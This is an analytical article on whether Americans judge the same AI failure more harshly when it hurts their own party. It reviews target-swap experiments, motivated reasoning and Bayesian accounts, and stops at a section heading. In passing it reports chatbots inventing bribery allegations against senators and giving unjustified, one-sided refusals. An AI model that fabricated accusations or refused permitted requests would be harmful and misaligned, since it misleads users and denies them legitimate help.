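# Partisan double standards in public judgments of AI misbehavior and their effect on accountability

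## What a partisan double standard about an AI failure is

People hold a partisan double standard about an AI failure when they judge the same failure more harshly if it hurts their own political side than if it hurts the other. Psychologists and political scientists have studied such double standards for decades, mostly in how people judge politicians, policies and crimes. They now matter for AI too, because chatbots answer political questions for very many people, and because companies and governments decide what to fix partly based on complaints. Nearly all the evidence is American, so the two sides here are Democrats and Republicans.

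Suppose a voter asks a chatbot whether a certain senator has ever broken the law. The chatbot falsely replies that the senator took a bribe from a road-building firm, and it links to two news articles that do not exist. Now suppose two versions of this story are identical except that the senator is a Republican in one and a Democrat in the other. Someone without a double standard condemns the failure equally in both.

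### Target, source and severity

People who argue about a real case of this sort often fail to separate three things. The *target* is the person, party or group that the failure hurts or slights. The *source* is the model that produced the failure, along with the company or owner behind it. *Severity* is how bad the failure is regardless of whom it affects, so an invented felony is more severe than a grudging tone. For example, after Google's Gemma model made up criminal allegations against a Republican senator, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), a press release from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, called the episode "a catastrophic failure of oversight" and part of a pattern of bias against conservatives in Google's products. A reader who agrees could be objecting to the falsehood, to Google, or to the harm to a conservative senator.

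The source needs particular care, because a reaction to the source can look just like a reaction to the target. If a chatbot whose owner gives money to Republicans slanders a Democratic senator, Democrats may suspect intent, but if it slanders a Republican senator, they will probably assume it was an error. Their condemnation would differ even if they cared equally about both senators. Researchers can deal with this by hiding the source, as in the experiment that the Polarization Research Lab announced in *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), where Americans compared anonymized answers from 24 models. Or they can vary the source, as *Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026) did in China, where a foreign or a domestic chatbot corrected misinformation about the climate. Neither design varies who gets hurt, so neither can detect a double standard about targets.

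The failures vary. A model can make false claims about a politician. It can refuse one side what it grants the other, such as by writing a flattering poem about one party's leader and declining to write one about the other's. Its answers can have a *slant*, a systematic lean toward one party or ideology. It can produce hateful output about a group, and an image model can alter a picture to mock or incriminate someone. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) divides bias in text answers into five categories: one-sided coverage, unjustified refusals, political opinions that the model presents as its own, language that dismisses the user's viewpoint, and language that amplifies it.

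### The target-swap test

A *target-swap test* is an experiment that changes only the target's political side and keeps the failure and the source the same. The researcher assigns each respondent at random to one version of the story and asks how strongly they condemn what the chatbot did. Because assignment is random, a reliable difference in the ratings must come from the swap.

The design comes from older work on what Ditto, Liu and colleagues call "matched" information in *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (2018). In one classic experiment they describe, supporters and opponents of the death penalty rated the methods of invented studies on whether it deters murder. The methods stayed the same and only the results changed, yet people on each side rated the research more highly when the results supported their view. The reasoning behind all such designs is that a judgment should not change when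 only an irrelevant detail does.

It is hard to establish that the detail really is irrelevant. A respondent who believes that Republican senators take more bribes than Democratic ones might find the false story about the Republican less outlandish, and so judge it a smaller error. That prior expectation may be mistaken, but applying it is not the same as favoritism. Ditto and colleagues concede that experimenters can rarely rule out such expectations. They recommend matching the two versions in every other respect and asking about the quality of the information itself, so that respondents' general opinion of its conclusion does not affect their answers. In the senator's case, that means telling respondents that the bribe never happened, then asking about the chatbot's conduct and not the senator's character.

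The swap holds the failure itself fixed, but it does not control for what people believe about other chatbot failures. A Republican who thinks that chatbots usually err against Republicans may see the invented bribe as part of a pattern and judge it worse for that reason.

Some failures are also easier than others to test by swapping the target's party. An invented crime has one target, whose party can be changed with a single word, but a slanted answer about immigration has no exact counterpart on the other side. In OpenAI's test questions, for example, the charged liberal prompt on the border is a complaint about "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum. The charged conservative prompt is a claim that the country is "being invaded" and a request for the military. These prompts differ in much more than their politics. Ditto and colleagues left such loosely matched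 material out of their analysis, and a target-swap test built on slanted answers would need similar caution.

### Measuring it

Each respondent rates their condemnation from 0 (none) to 10 (the strongest possible). Each party's difference is its respondents' average rating when the target is on their own side minus their average rating when the target is on the other side. The measure is the average of the two parties' differences. The figures below are invented.

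| Respondents | Republican target | Democratic target | Own side minus other side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Republicans | 7.8 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Democrats | 6.1 | 7.5 | 1.4 |

The double standard is (1.9 + 1.4) / 2 = 1.65 points. Zero would mean the target's side made no difference on average, and a negative number would mean people were harder on failures that hurt their opponents than on failures that hurt their own side.

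Subtracting within each party removes any general difference in strictness between the parties. If Republicans condemned every AI failure one point more than Democrats did, both Republican ratings would rise by one point and the 1.9 would not change.

Averaging the two parties' differences also removes any extra condemnation that both parties give to the same target. Suppose both parties rate the Republican version one point worse, perhaps because the Republican senator in the story is better known. Republicans now give 8.8 to the Republican target and 5.9 to the Democratic one, a difference of 2.9. Democrats still give 7.5 to the Democratic target but now give 7.1 to the Republican one, so their difference falls to 0.4. The average of 2.9 and 0.4 is still 1.65. In general, extra condemnation *c* adds *c* to one party's difference and subtracts *c* from the other's, so the average does not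 change.

However, the two party figures mean little on their own. Anyone who saw only 2.9 and 0.4 would conclude that Republicans are far more partisan than Democrats, even though the only thing that has changed in this example is an opinion the parties share. A claim that one party has the larger double standard therefore also needs a reason to think that both versions are equally bad.

Real data show a similar pattern. Bernstein, Martin and Zambrotta summarize a study that they and a colleague published in 2023. The researchers told college students about actions that had occurred under both Barack Obama and Donald Trump, but named only one of the two presidents to each student. On a five-point scale, Republicans supported drone strikes 0.55 points more under Trump's name, and Democrats supported them 0.30 points more under Obama's. These differences average about 0.43 points. However,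 the study varied who acted, which corresponds to varying the source of an AI failure, not its target.

A double standard can also go undetected when nearly everyone answers at the same end of the scale. Druckman, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Punishment*, asked Americans to sentence people for six political crimes, from protesting without a permit to murder, and found less consistent partisan bias for the severe ones. Average support for pardoning the murderer was under 5 on a scale of 100, whatever the party. Similarly, if everyone gave a chatbot failure the worst possible rating, researchers could not detect a double standard from those ratings, even if respondents had one.

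### Condemning too little and condemning too much

A difference of 1.9 points among Republicans could mean that they underreact to harm to Democrats or that they overreact to harm to Republicans. To tell these apart, an experiment needs a third version in which the senator has no stated party. If Republicans rate that version 6.0, their 5.9 for a Democratic target is about normal and their 7.8 for a Republican target is too high. If they rate it 7.7, the 7.8 is about normal and the 5.9 is too lenient. The difference matters for accountability because underreaction lets failures pass, while overreaction brings more punishment on a company than the same failure would ordinarily attract.

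Zyla (2024), in *Partisan Bias in Episodes of Political Violence*, ran a three-version experiment of this kind outside AI. According to Dolan (2024), in *We judge political violence differently based on victim's party affiliation, study shows*, 342 students at a southwestern university read about a student who sent death threats to a history professor over a grade. The threats described the professor as a Democrat, as a Republican, or without mentioning a party. Participants wanted harsher penalties when the professor shared their party. When the professor belonged to the other party, they wanted about the same penalty as when no party was mentioned. This suggests that they added punishment for threats against their own side rather than reducing it for threats against the other. But with a convenience sample of that size split three ways, the experiment could easily have missed a modest reduction.

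Druckman and colleagues varied the wrongdoer's party, again with a version that gave no clear party. In their first study, of 2,640 white Americans, respondents gave wrongdoers from the other party sentences about half a point longer on an 11-point scale than wrongdoers with no clear party. They showed no consistent leniency toward their own party, so this too looks like condemning too much. In the protest scenario, however, the target changes along with the wrongdoer, because the Democrat leads a protest against Republicans and the Republican leads one against Democrats. A Republican's extra harshness might therefore come from dislike of the Democrat or from sympathy for the Republican targets, a complication that bears directly on AI. *Mind the gap*, a preprint on violence at a political rally, varied the party of both attacker and victim for a similar reason, and found that strong partisans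 were nearly three times as likely to justify violence against the other side as violence against their own.

The neutral version is an imperfect baseline. Respondents may assume a party when the story doesn't mention one. Druckman and colleagues raise a similar concern about the versions of their story that left out the wrongdoer's race. People could also be too lenient about AI failures in general, in which case a harsher rating than the neutral one might be closer to what the failure deserves.

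### Where a difference in ratings could come from

Even a well-run target swap can only measure a double standard, not explain it. One possible explanation is *motivated reasoning*, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one already wants. For example, a Democrat may think that all chatbots make things up after reading that one slandered a Republican, but may wonder who owns the company if the chatbot slandered a Democrat.

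*Hostile media perception* is the tendency of people on opposing sides of an issue to see the same coverage as biased against them. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985), pro-Israeli and pro-Arab viewers watched identical television reports on the Beirut massacre, and each group rated the reports as slanted against its own side. This was partly because the groups disagreed about the merits of the dispute, and so about what fair coverage would look like. With chatbots, this tendency affects whether people see a failure at all, before they judge how severe it is. Two users could read the same balanced answer and both report it as biased, in opposite directions.

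An *elite cue* is a signal from a party's politicians or commentators about what supporters should think of an issue. In a 2003 experiment that Ditto and colleagues describe, Democrats and Republicans read identical welfare policies, and both groups liked a policy better when they believed most of their own party in Congress backed it. A target-swap test normally contains no such signal, so it measures how people react before any politician has told them how to react. They may react quite differently a week into a public controversy.

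Finally, the ratings may be partly for show. *Expressive responding* means giving a survey answer to support one's side without quite believing it. A Republican might privately think the slander of a Republican senator deserves a 7 but enter a 10 to signal that the party is under attack. Bullock and Lenz (2019) conclude in *Partisan Bias in Surveys* that differences between Democrats' and Republicans' answers about facts often do not reflect sincere and considered disagreement, and that it is hard to establish what they do reflect. They also consider congenial inference, in which respondents put an answer together on the spot from whatever party-friendly thoughts come to mind first. With factual questions, researchers can offer money for correct answers and see whether the gap shrinks. There is no correct amount of condemnation to reward, so the problem is harder to remove from a study of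 AI failures. It may also matter less there than in a study of private belief, since a company that receives an angry complaint has little means of knowing whether the sender was sincere.

### From judgment to accountability

*Accountability* is the process by which people notice a failure, explain it, correct it and, where warranted, punish it. Public judgment can influence that process through ratings, company decisions and regulation. A company may train the next version of a model on which answers users or paid raters chose. Executives may change or withdraw a product in response to complaints, and legislators and enforcement agencies may take up the complaints of their own supporters.

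How much a double standard distorts accountability depends on which of three accounts of the public is most accurate. The first is that people judge an AI failure by whose side it hurts. If so, a target-swap test, which changes only the side harmed, should show a clear gap in judgments among both Democrats and Republicans. The second is that Democrats and Republicans react to real differences in what models do and who owns them, so most of the gap between the parties should disappear once an experiment holds the failure and its source fixed. The third is that the public mostly agrees and politicians create the conflict. *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) offers some support for this account by reporting that even many Democrats perceive nearly all models as left-leaning.

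## The view that people judge an AI failure by whose side it hurts

Political psychologists who expect a double standard think that partisans have principles but apply them harder when their own side gets hurt, usually without noticing. Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2018) point out in *When do we care about political neutrality* that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans tell pollsters they prefer neutral news sources to ones that share their views. Majorities also want voting districts without partisan bias, even if bias would win their own party more seats. Yet a Republican could judge a chatbot more harshly for inventing a bribe by a Republican senator than for inventing one by a Democrat, without deciding to be unfair, because a slight bias in each of several judgments is enough to produce the difference.

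### How strong the general tendency is

The broadest evidence comes from the meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) by Ditto and colleagues. It covered 51 experiments in which 18,815 American participants evaluated matched information that either suited or challenged their politics. The average correlation between political fit and a favorable evaluation was 0.245, where 0 means no bias and 1 would mean that political fit alone determined the evaluation. With two groups of equal size, this is a difference of about half a standard deviation. If ratings of a chatbot failure on the 0-to-10 scale had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, a bias of this size would make condemnation about 1.25 points higher when the failure hurt the respondent's own side.

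Liberals and conservatives showed nearly the same bias, at 0.235 and 0.255. The team had not assumed it would find this. Ditto (2019), replying to critics, wrote that the team's laboratory had earlier published findings on both sides of the question. Partisans, however, expect a large difference. When the team asked 951 visitors to a research website how well "biased" described the average member of each party, Democrats and Republicans each thought it fit the other party much better than their own.

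The average is a poor guide to any particular case, though. Correlations in single studies ran from 0.001 to 0.696, and the team estimated that the true effect in most studies of this kind would lie between about zero and 0.49. The nine unpublished studies averaged 0.139, against 0.266 for the published ones, so the published literature may overstate the bias, although two further checks for missing studies found no sign of this. None of the 51 experiments dealt with AI. But bias was about as large when researchers changed the content of the information (0.236) as when they changed who stood behind it (0.251), so partisans evidently do not need a partisan speaker to react to, which makes the meta-analysis more relevant to chatbots.

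In a later review, *Partisan Bias in Political Judgment*, Ditto, Celniker and colleagues (2024) again describe favoritism toward one's own side as robust. They attribute it to a mix of motives and ordinary inference but take no position on whether it is irrational. Those who defend partisans as reasonable start their argument from that question.

A recent experiment isolated the effect of motives. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski gave over 600 Americans a sham personality test and then randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs*. Participants then judged statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece," and accepted claims that flattered their team more readily than claims that flattered the other. Because the teams were assigned at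 random, they could not have differed systematically in what they already knew about either country. Wanting a claim to be true was therefore enough to make people accept it more readily, even when they had joined their team only minutes earlier.

### From noticing to punishing

Before people demand that a company answer for an AI failure, they have to notice the failure, accept that it happened, judge whether someone intended it, judge how bad it was, and decide what should follow. Party loyalty can affect each step, and small differences compound. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 70% of people pass each of the five steps when a failure hurts the other side, and 80% when it hurts their own. Then about 17% (0.7 to the fifth power) would demand action when the failure hurts the other side, and about 33% when it hurts their own. Real experiments cover one or two steps each, with different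 people, so multiplying their effects together would be guesswork.

Readers in *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively* perceived less bias in articles that matched their own politics. Liberals saw more bias in conservative articles than conservatives did, and less in liberal ones. Neither warning readers about bias in advance nor marking the biased passages shrank this gap. A Democrat may therefore mistake an AI answer slanted toward Democrats for fact and never report it. An invented crime is easier to recognize than a slant, but someone still has to click the links to find that the cited articles don't exist, and people who already dislike the accused senator have less reason to check.

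Partisanship can affect whether people accept that an event happened. In fall 2020 the political scientists Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger surveyed 5,724 Americans and asked them to tell real news clips from deepfakes (fabricated videos made with AI). WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that partisanship mattered more for the real clips than for the fakes. Half of Republicans, but only 20% of Democrats, accepted genuine footage in which Barack Obama hinted at a post-election deal with Russia's president. A genuine clip of Donald Trump urging caution about COVID-19 convinced 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats.

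The Obama clip embarrassed a Democrat, so Democrats had a reason to call it fake. A screenshot of a chatbot slandering a Democrat instead embarrasses the chatbot's maker and gives Democrats a grievance. The same partisan motive should make Democrats quicker to believe the screenshot, and Republicans quicker to suspect that someone doctored it or deliberately prompted the model to produce the slander.

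How much loyalty affects belief also depends on the setting. *Truth and Bias, Left and Right* used a realistic supply of news items and found that whether an item fit people's politics influenced liberals' beliefs more than conservatives'. *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* reports two survey experiments by Kim in which partisans accepted unwelcome as well as welcome evidence when nothing in the material stirred up their feelings. An angry post about an AI failure usually does stir up feelings.

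Bernstein and colleagues showed students a real passage in which Martin Luther King Jr. condemned both Black supremacy and white supremacy, and attributed it either to King or to Trump. Republicans saw no racism in it under either name. Democrats saw none under King's name but rated it as far more racist under Trump's. The words were identical, so Democrats must have judged them partly by what they believed about the speaker. People can likewise infer the intent behind a chatbot's insult from what they believe about the company.

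However, the evidence on this step is mixed. In *Actual and Perceived Partisan Bias in Judgments of Political Misinformation as Lies*, Reins and Wiegmann ran two experiments with a total of 1,040 people and found that a deceiver's party had only a weak effect on whether partisans called the deception a lie. Both experiments described politicians who misled people deliberately, and such clear intent leaves less room for party to affect the judgment. Intent is rarely clear with a chatbot, since a false bribery claim could come from a political lean in the training data or from the ordinary tendency of language models to make things up.

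**Judging severity.** *Mine is a likable rogue, yours is a degenerate criminal* (Claassen and Ensley, 2017) reports the best-known experiment on this step, a survey of a thousand Americans about dirty tricks in election campaigns. Some respondents read that a campaign had stolen its opponent's yard signs. Others read that a campaign had made automated calls giving the opponent's supporters the wrong polling times. The survey randomly varied whether the campaign was Democratic or Republican. Partisans rated the same trick as more serious and less justified when the other party had done it. In the meta-analysis, the effect is a correlation of 0.194, a little below the average.

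Independents in that survey judged the tricks about as partisans judged their own party's. So the bias came from partisans judging the other party unusually harshly, rather than from excusing their own. In the experiments on death threats and political crimes, the bias also looked like too much condemnation rather than too little. Claassen and Ensley had also expected people to rate the deceptive calls as much worse than the stolen signs, because the calls could keep voters from the polls, but they found no appreciable difference. One reason may be that each respondent read about only one trick and had nothing to compare it with. Most people who read about an AI failure in the news also see only a single case.

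Partisanship has a real but modest effect on the punishment people demand. Cardiff University's *Americans overwhelmingly support punishing political violence* reports that respondents who had to choose which perpetrators of political violence to release were 6 percentage points more likely to free a member of their own party than an opponent. PsyPost's *Voters from both parties largely agree on how to punish* reports an extra sentence of about four months for an opponent, while acts that caused severe injury drew sentences years longer than vandalism did.

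In Zyla's death-threat experiment, anxiety, not anger, accounted for the harsher penalties. Dolan reports that students felt more anxious when the threatened professor shared their party, and that this anxiety went with a preference for severe penalties such as expulsion. If the same holds for AI, people may punish a chatbot's slander of their own senator partly because they worry that it could slander them next.

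### Bias and technology without a partisan culprit

Most of those experiments involve a human wrongdoer with a party affiliation. Yair and Sulitzeanu-Kenan came closer to studying a chatbot, because they asked how people react to bias in a news article or on a social media platform. They also separated whether a bias exists from how much it matters, two questions that people conflate in public arguments.

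Their American study was based on a real allegation, made in May 2016 by a former Facebook worker, that colleagues had routinely kept news of interest to conservatives out of the site's "trending" section. The researchers asked 196 people to suppose that this was true. Among liberals, 65% agreed that it would amount to political bias against conservatives, as did 92% of conservatives. Of those who agreed, conservatives rated its seriousness 5.17 out of 7 and liberals rated it 3.80. Nearly 92% of these conservatives wanted Facebook to change how it selected news, compared with 76% of these liberals. This fits the view that people judge a failure by whose side it hurts, but the study only tested an allegation of bias against conservatives, so the result could also mean that conservatives judge such failures more strictly in general.

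An experiment in Israel deals with that problem. Researchers randomly gave 344 Israelis one of two articles about a speech by Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, who leads the country's main right-wing party. One article favored him and the other was hostile to him. Participants then said whether, as the editor, they would demand a correction before publishing the article.

| Voters | Article hostile to Netanyahu | Article favorable to Netanyahu | Own side hurt minus other side hurt |
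| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right-wing | 54.6% | 13.2% | 41.4 points |
| Left-wing | 25.0% | 30.6% | 5.6 points |

The two differences average 23.5 percentage points, a substantial double standard. Readers on average placed the hostile article further from neutral than the favorable one, which could by itself raise the right's figure and lower the left's. The figures therefore don't show that the Israeli right is seven times as partisan as the left.

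Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, made a similar distinction in the United States. They showed people false headlines that favored one party or the other and asked whether a platform should remove them. They found some evidence that Democrats were more lenient toward falsehoods that helped their own party. But the larger gap was between Republicans and Democrats, regardless of which party a headline helped. Even Republicans who agreed that a headline was false were about half as likely as Democrats to want it removed, and more than twice as likely to call removal censorship. A partisan gap in polls on AI can likewise reflect disagreement about the remedy rather than a double standard about who was harmed.

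People can also support or oppose regulating a technology depending on whom it helps. Baum, Meissner and Krasnova (2021), in *Partisan self-interest is an important driver for people's support for the regulation*, surveyed 1,549 Americans about online political ads that campaigns aim at narrow groups of voters. Each party's supporters believed that such ads swayed the other party's voters more. The researchers then told a random half that targeted ads on Facebook had raised Republican turnout in 2016 and had not affected Democrats. Republicans who learned this wanted less regulation than other Republicans did. The information did not change support for regulation among Democrats, who already believed that the ads swayed Republicans more.

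The shift among Republicans was small, at 0.15 standard deviations (p = 0.04), or less than a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted only people who trusted the information. Concern about privacy also predicted support for regulation about twice as strongly as beliefs about partisan advantage did. So I'd conclude at most that partisan advantage can shift opinion about a technology, but only weakly compared with people's other reasons.

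For *Partisan or Principled* (2025), Paul Teas, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, first gave 980 people stories in which officials cut the time for mail-in voting, ignored warnings about hacked voting machines or vetoed a popular bill from the opposition (described in Petrova, 2026, *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party*). Each action helped the reader's party, hurt it or had no stated effect on it. Members of both parties objected less when their own side gained and more when it lost. Republicans who approved of a violation that helped their party called it fair but did not call it more democratic, so they seem to have known that it broke a democratic norm.

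Mail-in voting was an exception. Republicans objected less than Democrats to restricting it, even when their party gained nothing. Teas therefore ran a second experiment, in which 1,372 people read about a governor whose budget cuts closed polling places, or a president who banned a political group from running for office by labeling it terrorist. Republicans and Democrats responded almost identically. Teas attributes the exception to political leaders having spent years attacking and defending mail-in ballots. Similarly, if one party's leaders spend years calling AI companies biased, their supporters may come to judge every chatbot failure more harshly, whoever it hurts, and a target-swap test would not count that as a double standard.

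### What has to be true for this to apply to AI

Claassen and Ensley, Druckman and colleagues, Bernstein and colleagues, and the Cardiff researchers all asked participants to judge people from their own party or the other. An AI model has no party membership, so applying these findings to AI requires assuming either that harm to one's own side is enough to set off the bias, or that people treat the model as if it belonged to a party.

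The dirty-tricks experiment cannot show whether people reacted to the culprit's party or the victim's, because both change together. When a Democratic campaign steals yard signs, for example, it steals them from Republicans. The victim also changes with the culprit in Druckman and colleagues' protest scenario. If the culprit's party caused most of the reaction, little of it will appear when a chatbot does the harm. Zyla's experiment is better evidence for the assumption about harm, because only the victim's party changed, and the Israeli experiment also supports it. Teas's stories fall somewhere in between, because readers could guess an official's party from who gained.

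The assumption that people assign the model a party is plausible for some companies, because politicians and owners often take sides. But it makes people's judgments harder to predict. Republicans who see a chatbot as Democratic might suspect intent only when it slanders a Republican, or they might condemn its slander of either party as more proof that the product is bad.

Partisans who excuse a politician from their own party do so partly out of loyalty, which people usually don't feel toward a chatbot. Any leniency toward an AI failure that hurts the other side would have to come from indifference to the harm or enjoyment of it. This is another reason to expect a double standard about AI to consist mainly of extra anger when a failure hurts one's own side.

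AI failures might also leave more room for partisan loyalty than political scandals do. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning*, argues that partisans stop making excuses when both the evidence of severe misconduct and the responsibility for it are clear. A national survey happened to be under way in Britain when a video emerged in the Partygate scandal, which concerned gatherings in government offices during the pandemic. After the video, even the governing party's own supporters rated the government's performance lower. When a chatbot slanders someone, the evidence can be clear if the company confirms the output. Responsibility is harder to establish, because critics can blame the company, the training data or the user who wrote the prompt, whichever they prefer.

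### Whether respondents mean it

A skeptic can accept all these numbers and still attribute much of the bias to expressive responding. Studies that pay for accuracy support this objection. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber (2015) offered people small sums for correct answers and for admitting that they did not know, which sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions. Similar payments would probably also shrink the 30-point gap over the Obama footage.

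Paying people for correct answers does not always remove the pattern. Baum and colleagues offered $1 for correctly estimating which party's Facebook campaigns had drawn more likes, shares and comments before the 2018 elections. Among people who had not received the information about 2016, each side still tended to name the other party, much as it had without payment. The Spain and Greece experiment also weakens the objection somewhat, since presumably few Americans had much desire to show loyalty to Team Greece.

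Studies that pay participants for accuracy address only the early steps of a judgment, such as whether people believe the chatbot really said what was reported. To test whether the condemnation itself is sincere, researchers could attach a cost to it, for example by letting respondents give up part of their fee to have a complaint sent to the company. Baum and colleagues instead told participants that their combined answers would go to Congress, intending to encourage honesty. This also gave participants a reason to exaggerate. People who file real complaints in the hope of changing a chatbot have the same reason.

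## The view that the two parties are reacting to real differences

Republicans and Democrats could react differently to AI failures even if both are sincere and fair-minded. They may have learned different things about chatbots before they hear of a new incident. Chatbots may in fact lean toward one party, and people on one side may break more rules. Someone who takes this view can accept that a chatbot's slander of a Republican senator angers Republicans more than Democrats, and still deny that either party is favoring its own side.

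### Different starting beliefs

*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) criticizes the two designs that researchers most often use to detect motivated reasoning. One changes a study's results, as in the death penalty experiment, and the other changes which party backs a policy, as in the welfare experiment. Both designs assume that switching versions changes nothing relevant except what the reader would like to be true, an assumption called excludability. The paper argues that this assumption often fails. In *The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (2023), the philosopher Daniel Williams explains that people usually already believe the conclusions they want to reach, so an experimenter who changes whether a conclusion is welcome also changes whether it fits the reader's existing beliefs.

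A target-swap test is open to the same objection, since a Republican may already see an invented bribe as part of a pattern.

Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much this can matter:

P(slant | incident) = P(incident | slant) × P(slant) / P(incident)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Republican thinks there is a 70% chance that a certain model is slanted against Republicans, and a Democrat thinks there is a 20% chance. The model then falsely claims that a Republican senator took a bribe. Both people agree that the chance of such an incident is 60% if the model is slanted and 20% if it isn't, since any chatbot sometimes makes things up.

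- The Republican's new belief is (0.7 × 0.6) / (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.42 / 0.48 = 0.875.
- The Democrat's new belief is (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28, or about 0.43.

Neither the Democrat nor the Republican reasoned badly. They agreed that the incident was three times as likely if the AI was slanted as if it wasn't, and both became more suspicious. But if each wants an investigation once they think the AI is more likely slanted than not, only the Republican will ask for one.

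This explains a gap between the parties, but not necessarily a double standard. Suppose the model slanders a Democratic senator instead. A model slanted against Republicans would do that less often than an unslanted one, say with a probability of 0.1 rather than 0.2. The Republican's belief in slant then falls to 0.54 and the Democrat's to 0.11. Both should therefore find the slander of the Republican more suspicious than the slander of the Democrat, by similar amounts (0.34 and 0.32). If their condemnation follows their suspicion, a researcher who averages how much more each person condemns slander of their own party will find almost no difference. Starting beliefs can produce a double standard in both parties only if each party suspects the model of slant against itself. This is plausible for Republicans and most chatbots, but less so for Democrats, many of whom also perceive nearly all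 models as left-leaning. An exception might be a chatbot such as Grok, whose owner, Elon Musk, promotes it as "anti-woke."

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, explain that motives are hard to tell from beliefs because two different mental processes would produce the same data, a problem known as observational equivalence. Their example is a climate skeptic who dismisses a scientific report but accepts a news article calling climate change a hoax. The skeptic might want to remain a skeptic, or might trust the news outlet more than scientists. In an experiment by Bolsen and Druckman, a message about the scientific consensus on climate change persuaded Democrats and less-informed Republicans but not well-informed Republicans. Those Republicans may have resisted an unwelcome conclusion, or they may already have had little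 confidence in climate scientists.

Druckman and McGrath argue that the evidence for motivated reasoning on climate change is thin, though they don't claim that such reasoning is rare. They stress that the two explanations call for different remedies. People who distrust a source may change their minds when the evidence meets their standards of credibility, while people protecting a conclusion first need a different motive. An AI company faces the same uncertainty about its critics. Letting a respected outsider inspect the logs after an incident may satisfy those who doubted its word, but not those who wanted it to be guilty.

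Some defenders of the motivated account reply that the starting beliefs also come from wishful thinking. Williams answers that this may be true, but the experiments can't show it, because participants already held those beliefs when they arrived. The Republican in the example might have reached 0.7 by reading outlets that report only the chatbot failures that hurt conservatives, in which case she would be reasoning well from a lopsided sample.

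### What starting beliefs cannot excuse

The critique is weakest when people judge identical acts whose nature is not in doubt. Ditto (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, gives the example of dirty campaign tricks. A partisan may reasonably expect the other party to play more of them, but that is no reason to think the same trick is dirtier when the other party plays it. Ditto makes the same point about an experiment in which people were more likely to accept an ambiguous ballot mark as a valid vote when it favored their own candidate.

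Ditto also argues that the critics misuse Bayes' theorem. Under the theorem, prior beliefs affect a person's conclusion from the evidence, but the theorem doesn't require judging the evidence by how well it agrees with those beliefs. People who always did that would accept whatever suited them and never learn anything. Williams partly disagrees, arguing that even ideal reasoners use what they already know to judge a source when they are unsure how reliable it is, just as scientists rightly doubt a single study that contradicts a well-established finding.

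Both points seem right, but they apply to different judgments. It is uncertain whether a screenshot is genuine, or whether someone at the company meant the chatbot to lie, so people can legitimately draw on prior beliefs to decide. They have less reason to do so when judging how bad the failure was once its cause is known. Suppose the story states that engineers traced the invented bribe to a fault that mixed up people with similar names and affected equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. For readers who accept this, a suspicion that the model is slanted has no bearing on this failure. If they still condemn it at 7.8 out of 10 when it involves one senator and 5.9 when it involves the other, prior beliefs cannot justify the difference. A researcher running this test would also need to ask whether respondents believed the stated cause, because a suspicious partisan might take it for a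 cover-up.

Ordinary people seem to accept this standard. Ditto's team recruited 401 Americans online and told each of them about one of four typical results, such as people rating a study's methods more highly when it supports their politics. Whichever result they were told about, more than 90% called it bias, with no difference between liberals and conservatives. So people who apply a double standard are breaking a rule they would endorse, though this doesn't prove that their judgments are irrational.

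Newer experiments, such as the one with randomly assigned Spain and Greece teams, try to separate what people believe from what they want. Williams thinks these experiments appear to offer compelling evidence of motivated reasoning. But motivated reasoning demonstrated in a laboratory may not explain much of the anger after a real AI failure. Kim likewise concludes that earlier research does not justify calling partisan motivated reasoning pervasive or inevitable.

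### Whether the parties are equally biased

The dispute over rationality is part of a larger one about whether the two parties are alike. Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, reject the meta-analysis's conclusion that liberals and conservatives are about equally biased. They object that researchers chose the topics and materials of its 51 experiments for purposes other than comparing the two sides, and that these choices tended to hide differences. They also argue that the experiments may show only "beliefs affecting beliefs rather than desires affecting beliefs." If so, equal scores for liberals and conservatives are weak evidence that the two are equally biased.

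Ditto replies that most of the researchers weren't comparing the parties, so they had less reason to steer the result. The topics included abortion, gun control, immigration, taxes and campaign tactics, which are not easy cases. Ditto also reads Baron and Jost's critique as arguing that liberals must be less biased because their beliefs are closer to the facts, and rejects that argument. One side can hold more accurate beliefs because its news sources are better, even if both sides handle information equally badly.

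Even if Democrats were right more often about which chatbots make false claims, they could still judge a false claim about a Democrat more harshly than the same claim about a Republican. Their accuracy would be a reason to take their reports of failures seriously, but not to adopt their ratings of how bad each failure was.

Ryan and Aziz (2020), in *Is the Political Right More Credulous?*, tested whether people on the right are especially likely to believe false and damaging claims about their political opponents, a tendency that would bear directly on chatbot slander. They found no sign of it in an experiment on a representative sample of Americans, although earlier studies had found some. The current best guess is that the parties have similar tendencies, with differences that vary by topic. So a large gap in reactions to a particular chatbot probably reflects something about that chatbot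 or its coverage more than a general difference in character between Republicans and Democrats.

### Chatbots that really do lean

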